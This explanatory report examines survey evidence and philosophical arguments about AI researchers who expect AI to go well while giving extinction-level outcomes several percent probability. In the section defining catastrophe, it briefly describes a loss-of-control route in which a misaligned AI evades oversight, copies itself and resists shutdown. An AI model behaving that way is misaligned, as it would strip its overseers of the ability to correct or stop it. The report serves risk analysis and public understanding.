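# Expecting AI to go well while giving catastrophe a several percent chance

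## What it means to be optimistic and to fear a catastrophe

Many AI researchers expect advanced AI to turn out well for humanity. Many of them also put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%, 10% or more. An invented example helps show what such a person has claimed and what they have left open.

Call this person the example respondent: an AI researcher answering a question that AI Impacts, a research group, has put to thousands of real ones. The question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, use for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose HLMI will exist at some point. How good or bad will its overall effect on humanity be in the long run? The respondent has to divide 100% among five outcomes, and writes:

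- extremely good: 20%
- on balance good: 45%
- more or less neutral: 15%
- on balance bad: 12%
- extremely bad: 8%

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reprints the full wording, which gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best extreme and human extinction as an example of the worst. So the respondent gives good outcomes 65% and bad ones 20%, considers "on balance good" the most likely single result, and still sees about a one in twelve chance of something like extinction.

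### Reading the five numbers

Each figure is a credence, meaning a person's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a percentage or as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with an 8% credence in extinction is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a black ball, blindfolded, from a bag of 8 black balls and 92 white ones. The figure is not based on an observed rate of extinction, because nobody has observed a set of civilisations building HLMI.

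The five credences form a probability distribution because the outcomes don't overlap, cover every possibility, and have credences that add up to 100%. The median is the outcome at the 50% mark when the credences are added up from worst to best. Extremely bad (8%), bad (12%) and neutral (15%) outcomes total 35%, and the next 45% is "on balance good", so that is the median outcome. It would be the same whether the worst 8% stood for a nasty recession or for something worse than extinction. People who want to know about the worst outcomes therefore need to look at the tail risk, the probability on the worst and less likely end of the range, which is 8% here.

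The mean does take the bottom of the list into account, but "good" and "extinct" can't be averaged until each has a number for how good or bad it is. The mean, or expected value, is then the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its outcome's probability. The table shows this calculation for two invented scales that differ only in the value they give the last outcome.

| Outcome | Credence | Value, mild scale | Value, severe scale |
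|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | +2 | +2 |
| On balance good | 45% | +1 | +1 |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 12% | −1 | −1 |
| Extremely bad | 8% | −2 | −20 |
| **Expected value** | | **+0.57** | **−0.87** |

On the mild scale the sum is 0.40 + 0.45 − 0.12 − 0.16, so the future looks good on average. On the severe scale the last term becomes −1.60, which outweighs the other terms combined. The credences are the same in both columns. Only the judgment about how bad extinction is has changed, and expertise in machine learning can't settle that.

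Medians and means are also used to summarize many people's answers, and this use is easy to confuse with the other one. Suppose the example respondent and four colleagues put 0%, 2%, 8%, 10% and 50% on the worst outcome. The median answer is 8%, because two people are below it and two above. The mean is 14%, because one colleague's answer of 50% raises it. AI Impacts had to explain that the "median 5%" from its surveys means that the researcher in the middle of the field gives extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect them.

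### Four kinds of optimist

By the simplest standard, an optimist is someone who thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Grace and colleagues call respondents who meet this standard "net optimists". The example respondent is one, with 65% on good outcomes and 20% on bad ones. But the term also includes someone who puts 51% on "on balance good" and 49% on extinction, and few people would call that person an optimist in conversation.

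A stricter kind of optimist thinks the expected value of AI is positive. Whether the example respondent is one depends on which scale they would use to value the outcomes, which the survey didn't measure. Two researchers could give the same five numbers and disagree about whether to welcome the technology at all. Someone could also think AI will probably be a disappointment but is worth it on average for the chance of something wonderful, just as an investor may expect most of the start-ups in a portfolio to fail but the portfolio to make money.

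Optimism can also describe a person's temperament, which is separate from the probabilities they give. A hopeful person and a less hopeful one could both have written down 20, 45, 15, 12 and 8. People often mix the two in everyday talk. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer, points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. The example respondent could sincerely say "I'm optimistic", and listeners would not know that the figure was 8%.

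Lastly, a person can choose to act as if success is possible, whatever they think of the odds. The clearest case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk and one of the most pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of doom as above 95%. Yet in an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky says an earlier essay, *Death with Dignity*, was about "fighting for changes in log-odds". Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% chance of survival is odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so doubling the odds is the same size of step from any starting point, and someone who expects to lose can still make progress by this measure. Going from 1:19 to 2:19 raises the chance of survival from 5% to about 9.5%, and going from 1:1 to 2:1 raises it from 50% to 67%.

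The opposite attitude is fatalism, which people can hold even if they think catastrophe is much less likely. *What is "p(doom)"?* cites the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who complains that people in the AI industry treat the probability of doom as fixed, whatever they themselves do. The example respondent might think this way, or might just as well have switched to safety research last year because of the same 8% estimate.

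### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers who worry about the worst outcomes mostly have two routes in mind, which Scribner (2026) describes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. People could misuse very powerful AI, for example to make biological weapons. People could also lose control of an AI system whose goals differ from what its makers intended, and it could then evade oversight, copy itself and resist every attempt to shut it down.

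Either route might end in extinction, and forecasters have to define even that term. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports on a 2022 tournament that defined it as a human population below 5,000, so humanity could have counted as extinct even if a few villages had survived.

Under permanent disempowerment, humans survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but never regain any real say over their future. People disagree about whether this is as bad as extinction. In *quick polls on agi doom*, forum readers chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom, and one option was an AI that keeps around a thousand humans alive in a space station forever. According to the same page, many people who give great weight to the far future would count disempowerment as a catastrophe even if human welfare were rising fast, because humanity's potential would have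 been cut short.

AI Impacts' questions combine extinction and disempowerment in one phrase, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This report calls either one an "extinction-level outcome". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the survey, suspect that most respondents are thinking of such outcomes when they give a probability for "extremely bad", because respondents give similar answers to questions that explicitly mention extinction and disempowerment. The example respondent's 8% is a credence in an extinction-level outcome.

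Philosophers more often use the term "existential catastrophe". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves first considers defining it as the extinction of the human species, but rejects this because humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, and because some futures with survivors would be about as bad. Toby Ord's definition, which Hadshar quotes, is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This is broader than the tournament's definition, which is based on a headcount, so Ord could give a higher probability than the tournament's participants without disagreeing with them about AI.

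A global catastrophe is less severe than extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a common definition, the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With today's population that is over 800 million deaths, from which humanity could in principle recover. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on this scale by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction.

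Other people set a far lower threshold for "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). In FRI's survey, either $100 billion in damages or 50 deaths is enough for a "major harm event". A headline about the chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore close to useless unless it includes the threshold.

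"P(doom)" is the most popular of these terms and the loosest. It uses the mathematical notation for a probability, and Scribner explains it as shorthand for someone's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. People usually give the number without defining doom, and often without saying by when.

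### Dates and conditions

The missing date matters because the probability of a catastrophe can't fall as the period gets longer. Anyone who gives extinction by 2050 a 1% chance must give extinction by 2100 at least 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for AI-caused extinction was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so the estimate for 2100 was 150 times the one for 2030.

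There is also the question of what a number takes for granted. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The example respondent's 8% is conditional, because AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Now somebody asks for the chance that HLMI leads to an extinction-level outcome before 2100, and grants no such assumption. Say the respondent thinks there is a 75% chance that anyone builds HLMI in time for its effects to play out by then. The answer is 0.75 × 8%, or 6%. For 2035, with a 25% chance of HLMI in time, it is 2%. The respondent has not changed their mind about anything between 8%, 6% and 2%. (The sum treats HLMI as equally dangerous whenever it arrives, which many experts would dispute.)

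Real forecasters' estimates move in the same direction. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or something comparably transformative. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate short-range predictions, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Some of that rise may come from the wording, since the later question was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause.

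A forecast of catastrophe can also be conditional on the pace of AI progress. In FRI's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, goes through several of these readings (death within ten years, death within two hundred, death shortly after general intelligence, death shortly after superintelligence). He argues that people should drop the term because each reading involves a different disagreement, so people who compare numbers can misunderstand each other. Two researchers can also both say "5%" while disagreeing about how likely HLMI is and how dangerous it would be. One may be sure that HLMI is coming and give it a 5% chance of ending in disaster, while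 the other gives HLMI a 10% chance of ever existing and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does.

The condition people most often leave out is their own response. Yudkowsky's first objection to p(doom) is that the useful number is "action-conditional", meaning the probability of disaster given a particular course of action. The example respondent presumably arrived at 8% while expecting companies and governments to take some precautions, and might say 20% without them. The 8% is therefore not a reason to skip the precautions, because it assumes they will be taken.

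## How common the combination is among experts

In an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, about a third of the researchers who answered expected AI to go well while giving catastrophe a several percent chance. The survey asked each researcher about both, so the answers could be compared person by person. Most surveys of AI experts ask either how hopeful they are or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Other surveys therefore give more indirect evidence, and some of it seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts result.

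### The 2023 survey

According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%, and 2,704 answered the five-outcome question about HLMI's impact "on humanity, in the long run". The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025.

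Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents were net optimists, and that 48% of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Together, these figures mean that about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) held both views. The example respondent belongs to this group.

Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. More than half of that group (33 of the 58 percentage points) were net optimists, who think AI will probably turn out well.

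Similarly, 59% of net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. They are a smaller group, at most 19% of all respondents, because only 32% of respondents were not net optimists. AI Impacts says that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". "Usually" is fair if any probability above zero counts, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. But someone who gives each extreme a 1% chance doesn't have high hopes or dire concerns in the ordinary sense.

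The result also depends on the 5% cut-off. People like round numbers, and 5% was the median answer for extremely bad outcomes, so many respondents probably gave exactly 5%. At a cut-off of 10%, the share of all respondents drops from 58% to 38%. Grace and colleagues don't say how many of that 38% are net optimists, but their other figures limit the possible range. Of the 58% who gave at least 5%, about 33 percentage points are net optimists and 25 are not. Even if all 25 points gave 10% or more, the remaining 13 points of the 38% would have to be net optimists. So between about 13% and 33% of respondents expect AI to go well and put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so the exact share can be calculated.

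The mean answer for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, against the median of 5%. AI Impacts also gave each person one of three questions that mention extinction or permanent disempowerment outright:

- About half the respondents gave the chance that future AI advances cause such an outcome, and 47% of them put it at 10% or more.
- About a quarter gave the chance that it happens because humans can't control advanced AI, and 51% put it at 10% or more.
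- The remaining quarter gave the chance that AI advances cause it within the next hundred years, and 41% put it at 10% or more.

The median was 5% for two of these questions and 10% for the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first of them, compared with 9% for the five-outcome question, although both medians were 5%. Some of that gap presumably comes from the format, since the five-outcome answers had to add up to 100% and a higher probability for one outcome meant lower probabilities for the others.

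### Changes since 2016

AI Impacts had run nearly the same survey in 2016 and 2022, and Zhang and colleagues ran a related one in 2019. The table shows how answers about HLMI's long-run impact changed.

| Year of survey | Participants | Median, extremely good | Median, extremely bad | Mean, extremely bad | Gave 10% or more to extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 20% | 5% | – | – |
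| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

In every AI Impacts survey, the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The median for an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%.

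Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for the worst outcome fell again, from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts' expansion from two venues to six probably didn't cause the fall, because researchers from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else in 2023. The 2022 numbers are less reliable, because only 73% of that year's participants finished the survey, against 95% in 2023, and 559 people answered the question about long-run impact. Part of the apparent fall may be noise.

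The 2% median in 2019 may reflect changes to the questions rather than a dip in concern. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of them. Their five medians were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. These add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for a separate outcome, and no single respondent may have given all five.

The one-third figure dates from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047. Many of them may have changed their minds since then. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* covers AI Impacts' newer survey, from 2024.

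### Whether worried people answered more often

AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the people it contacted. If those who fear AI were more likely to respond, the survey would overestimate how common that fear is.

AI Impacts took several steps to limit this bias. It paid participants, sent reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 5% of participants dropped out after starting, and another 5% skipped an extinction question. AI Impacts calculated that if all of them had been the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

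A better test is to look at respondents with no strong interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. People who had thought so little about the subject seem unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey in order to exaggerate its dangers.

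This test can't detect people who didn't respond because they find the whole subject silly. A very small informal poll suggested that around 10% of non-respondents might have declined for reasons connected with their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. If it is, and all of these people are net optimists who give extremely bad outcomes almost no chance, they would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. If the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share holding both judgments would then fall from 33% to 30%. The combination would be rare only if far more sceptics declined than the poll suggests.

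The sample has two smaller known biases. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so a fuller sample might be slightly more moderate. The effect is limited because women were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher than that of others, so including more of them might raise the overall estimate.

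### Hope and fear in separate surveys

Other surveys have also found that optimism is common among experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Neither result shows how many experts are optimistic about AI and also consider such a catastrophe plausible.

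The most recent evidence comes from three 2026 waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which FRI collects forecasts every month from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters.

Wave 8, in April and May, covered AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, so some experts who expected a positive effect overall also expected losses.

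Wave 9 followed in May and June, and is the source of the 2% and 10% figures mentioned earlier for a global catastrophe by 2100. Wave 10, in June and July, turned to the benefits, which FRI describes in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In both waves FRI asked panelists to imagine slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, so their hopes and fears for each scenario can be set side by side. These are the experts' median forecasts:

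| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expected rapid AI progress to add ten years to the average American life and to multiply the chance of a global catastrophe this century by five. They also expected it to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% in recent decades. They expected a much smaller effect on how people feel. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, whatever the pace of AI.

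The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts gave a median 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30% if progress is slow. So although most of the panel expects AI to be good for the United States, its median expert also considers AI the largest source of global catastrophic risk if progress is rapid.

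The published medians do not show how many LEAP experts hold both judgments, so the typical expert may not. If the same experts answered Waves 8 and 9, at least 7.5% of the panel must hold both, because the 57.5% who expect a positive effect and the half who put the risk at 10% or more under rapid progress add up to 107.5%. At that minimum, most of the experts who see a risk that high would not expect a positive effect. The overlap could also be as large as 50%, if every expert who sees a risk that high also expects a positive effect.

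FRI can match individuals' answers across waves. For Wave 8, it compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had given nine months earlier. Matching Waves 8 and 9 in the same way would narrow the range to a single number, but that number would not measure quite the same thing as the AI Impacts figure. A panelist could expect AI to be good for the United States until 2046 but bad for the world by 2100, and so not be a net optimist about the long run.

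### Why other surveys find much more or much less fear

Some groups give far higher probabilities than the respondents to AI Impacts' survey. In February 2026, people connected with the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and key thinkers in AI safety, answered a survey about AI risk. The median estimate among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly was 25%, five times AI Impacts' median.

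The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the event, their median answer to almost the same extinction question that AI Impacts had used was in the 40% to 60% range. The Harvard version added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI progress, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked more than two years later. Still, it would be surprising if these changes alone moved the median from 5% to about 50%.

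Most of the difference probably comes from who was asked. People seldom spend an evening, let alone a career, on AI and extinction unless they already think the risk is serious. A milder version of this pattern appears within AI Impacts' sample, where respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Careful thought may make people more worried, or worried people may think about the risk more. A single survey can't separate these explanations, so the safety leaders' 25% is weak evidence that the wider field is underestimating the danger, and the field's 5% is equally weak evidence that the safety leaders are exaggerating it.

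Definitions also change the numbers, sometimes in an unexpected direction. LEAP's threshold of a tenth of the world's population is much lower than extinction, but AI Impacts also counts permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. Suppose 3 of the example respondent's 8 percentage points stand for a future in which everyone lives comfortably under the control of machines, and 2 of the 12 points on "on balance bad" stand for a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to recover. LEAP's definition excludes the first and includes the second, so the respondent's answer falls from 8% to 7%, even before anyone adds a deadline or a scenario for the pace of progress.

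By contrast, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry in a 2025 University College London (UCL) survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. It had about 4,250 respondents, roughly 50% more than AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, objects that the response rate was only 4% and that the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. These complaints are reasonable, but the two results would be compatible even if both surveys were flawless, because the UCL figure measures only which worry researchers put first. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still name false information as their main worry because they are almost certain that AI will spread it.

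Answers to another part of AI Impacts' survey fit this explanation. Participants rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. 86% said that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, 79% said so of the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% said so of dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. The scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly ranked seventh by the share of participants who called for extreme concern. The same body of researchers gave a median chance of 5% or 10% to an extinction-level outcome. Grace and colleagues add that a high rating might mean that a scenario is very likely, very harmful or both, and that the answers can't show which.

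*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes a similar question. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran this Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave their judgments over several rounds and saw the group's answers in between. Each expert picked, from 24 risks, the three that most concerned them as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so experts chose the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict.

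The five-year limit matters as much as the format. Someone who expects HLMI in the 2040s has little reason to choose a risk that depends on it when the question only covers the period to 2030. The example respondent could have named cyberattacks, disinformation and concentrated power to the Delphi researchers as the three most pressing risks, and disinformation to the UCL team as the main worry, while still giving an extinction-level outcome an 8% chance.

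## Whether the two judgments are consistent

The rules of probability allow a person to expect AI to go well while giving extinction an 8% chance, because they only limit how the person's credences fit together. The example respondent gives good outcomes 65% and extinction 8%, which leaves 27% for the outcomes in between. It is harder to say whether the respondent may leave out the numbers and simply tell people that AI will go well.

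Philosophers call credences coherent if they obey the rules of probability. A credence can't be below 0 or above 1. A claim that is bound to be true gets a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences.

The best-known argument for having coherent credences treats them as prices. Someone with a credence of 8% in a claim should think 8 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns 51% to a claim and 51% to its opposite. A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses 2 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book, and anyone with incoherent credences is open to one. The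 example respondent is not open to one, because tickets on all five outcomes would cost exactly $1 and pay exactly $1. Kemeny and Lehman each proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices can guarantee a loss.

Critics reply that nobody has to take the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a bookmaker who bought the two tickets instead of selling them would give the incoherent person a sure gain. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* therefore looks for the fault in the beliefs, not the losses. It is plainly a mistake to believe that AI will kill everyone while denying that it will either kill everyone or disempower them. Being more confident that AI will kill everyone than that it will do one or the other looks like the same mistake, even if nobody bets.

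Coherence is a low standard, though. Someone who gives extinction 99% and all other outcomes together 1% also meets it.

### From a percentage to a flat statement

The simplest account of how credences relate to ordinary beliefs is the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke. On this account, it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to have a high enough credence in it. Silva points out in *The Lockean Thesis* that philosophers agree on little about the threshold except that it lies between 50% and 100%.

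The threshold and the exact claim therefore determine what the example respondent may believe. They give 65% to "AI will go well" and 92% to "AI will not cause an extinction-level outcome". They may believe both if the threshold is 60%, but only the second if it is 90%. People easily switch from one claim to the other in conversation, but the respondent gives 27% to futures in which humanity keeps control and AI still does not benefit it.

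Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue that people need only weak evidence to be entitled to believe something in the everyday sense. Clarke disputes this in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, but if they are right, the respondent can say "I think it will go well" while giving that outcome a 65% chance, much as people say "I think it'll rain". Leaving out "I think" makes the statement stronger, because listeners no longer get any hint of the 35% chance that it won't go well. This matters more if MacFarlane (2023) is right, in *Belief*, that once people have credences, the purpose of outright belief is to coordinate with others. A colleague who hears "it will go well" may reasonably stop planning for the case in which it doesn't.

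### The lottery and the preface

Any threshold below 100% leads to trouble, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed with a fair lottery that has a million tickets and one prize. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, reprints the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Ticket 1 has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If a high probability is ever enough for belief, a rational person may believe that ticket 1 will lose.
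2. The same is true of every other ticket.
3. Anyone who may believe two claims separately may believe them together.
4. So a rational person may believe that all million tickets will lose.
5. But they know that one ticket will win, and nobody can rationally believe a claim and its opposite.

A lottery of eleven tickets is enough if the threshold is 90%, since each ticket has a 91% chance of losing. The example respondent's 8% is about the chance that a given ticket wins in a lottery of twelve. If the respondent is allowed to believe that there will be no extinction-level outcome because its probability is only 8%, they are also allowed to divide the whole future into twelve equally likely stories and believe of each one that it won't happen.

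Makinson found a related paradox as a graduate student, while reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose preface admitted that the book contained errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, set out the problem:

1. An author makes many statements in a book and has good reason to believe each of them.
2. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in the new book is false.
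3. If people may combine their beliefs, the author may believe that every statement in the book is true.
4. That contradicts the preface.

This version needs no numbers or threshold. Silva uses the lottery paradox to question one half of the Lockean thesis, that a high credence is enough for belief, and the preface paradox to question the other half, that belief requires a high credence. If an author may believe that their whole book is true, they may believe something they ought to consider very unlikely.

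### Small risks that add up

Both arguments depend on combining beliefs. Kyburg rejected that step and jokingly called insistence on it "conjunctivitis". Silva gives a reason to agree. If twelve independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all twelve are true is 28%. Someone who believed each claim and then combined them would believe something much more likely to be false than true.

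The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a company releases 20 models, and each independently has a 99.5% chance of causing no catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance that at least one does. A reviewer could sincerely call each model safe on the day of its release and still think there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one of those verdicts is wrong. These judgments are consistent because the 9.5% follows from the 99.5%. If releases continued at the same level of risk, the 139th would make at least one catastrophe more likely than not, although the reviewer would be as confident about that model as about the first.

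Real releases are probably not independent. If any hidden flaw were shared by all 20 models, so that they were either all safe or all unsafe, the total risk would be 0.5%. No matter how the risks are related, the total can't be more than their sum, which is 10% here. People can therefore keep combining beliefs if they keep track of the accumulated risk. Makinson suggests keeping the rule in roughly this form, as a "lossy" rule with calculable limits on the error.

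Even without the rule of combination, the book's author still holds a set of beliefs that can't all be true. In 1965 Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, which has the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that the author ought to change some of them. By 2012 Makinson accepted that it can be rational to hold inconsistent beliefs and was looking for criteria for when to tolerate them. This later position seems better, because the author has no way of knowing which statement to drop, just as the reviewer has no way of knowing which of the 20 models to hold back.

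### Stricter standards for belief

Philosophers who want to keep the rule of combination can require certainty for belief. Under that standard, nobody believes that ticket 1 will lose, and the author doesn't believe every statement in the book. The example respondent can't believe that AI will go well, or even that it won't cause an extinction-level outcome. Kyburg objected that this standard would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

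Roger Clarke tries to avoid that result in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* by letting credences vary with context. A researcher might treat humanity's survival as certain when choosing a pension, and give extinction an 8% chance on a survey the same afternoon. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects this approach, which implies that a person's credence can change when their evidence has not. The approach also makes it hard to say which answer is the researcher's real opinion about AI.

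A less drastic proposal keeps the credence fixed and varies the threshold for belief. The more a person stands to lose by being wrong, the more confident they have to be before they may believe something. The respondent's 92% may be enough for them to believe, while choosing a pension, that humanity will still be in charge when they retire, but it would not be enough for a regulator deciding whether to waive a safety test. This fits the way people talk, since many who would casually say "it'll be fine" would hesitate if somebody's life depended on it. The drawback is that a person can lose a belief without learning anything new, just because someone has asked them a more important question.

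Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that no probability threshold for belief can work, whether fixed or varying with the stakes. Suppose a blue bus hits a car, and the driver can prove only that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the city's blue buses. Most courts would not hold the company liable, although civil cases usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Now suppose a green bus hits a car, two companies each run half of the green buses, and a witness who is right 75% of the time identifies one company's bus. Buchak thinks this driver could win. The stakes are the same and the probability is lower, yet it seems reasonable to believe the witness and unreasonable to believe the Blue Bus Company was responsible because of its market share.

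Buchak also imagines Kelly, a game-show contestant who is 95% sure she won't win because another contestant chooses the winner and hates her. Kelly believes she won't win. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will choose the winner instead. Her credence rises to 99%, but she stops believing outright that she won't win and believes only that she almost certainly won't. Buchak concludes that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence, so neither a person's credences nor the stakes can settle what they ought to believe. One plausible explanation is that belief needs evidence with the right causal connection to the fact. A witness would probably have said something different if another company's bus had hit the car, but the market shares would have been the same.

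Two AI researchers could then both give extinction an 8% chance but differ in what they are entitled to believe. One got the figure from surveys of experts. The other has studied how developers could detect and correct dangerous goals in AI systems, and has specific reasons to think they will succeed. On Buchak's account, only the second might be entitled to believe that AI won't cause extinction. But holding that belief would risk being wrong, because believing something rules out its opposite in a way that having a high credence does not. If extinction happened, the second researcher would have been wrong, whereas the first had only assigned it a low probability.

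Some philosophers doubt that belief and credence are two separate states of mind. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel, 2022), Clarke treats belief as a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that belief without degrees exists at all. Desires vary in strength, and nobody concludes from the plain word "desire" that there are also desires with no strength. If belief is similar, then once the example respondent has said 65%, there may be no further fact about whether they "really believe" that AI will go well.

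This dispute matters less in practice than one might expect. Even Buchak, who thinks people need beliefs to hold each other responsible, accepts that the standard rule for choosing actions uses credences rather than beliefs. Even if a researcher with an 8% credence in disaster is entitled to say "it will go well", they are not entitled to plan as if that credence were zero.

### Hoping and fearing at once

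People can hope for something without believing it will happen. On the standard philosophical account, hoping for an outcome means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all versions of this account set no minimum probability. So Yudkowsky, who gives humanity less than a 5% chance, can hope that AI goes well, and the example respondent certainly can.

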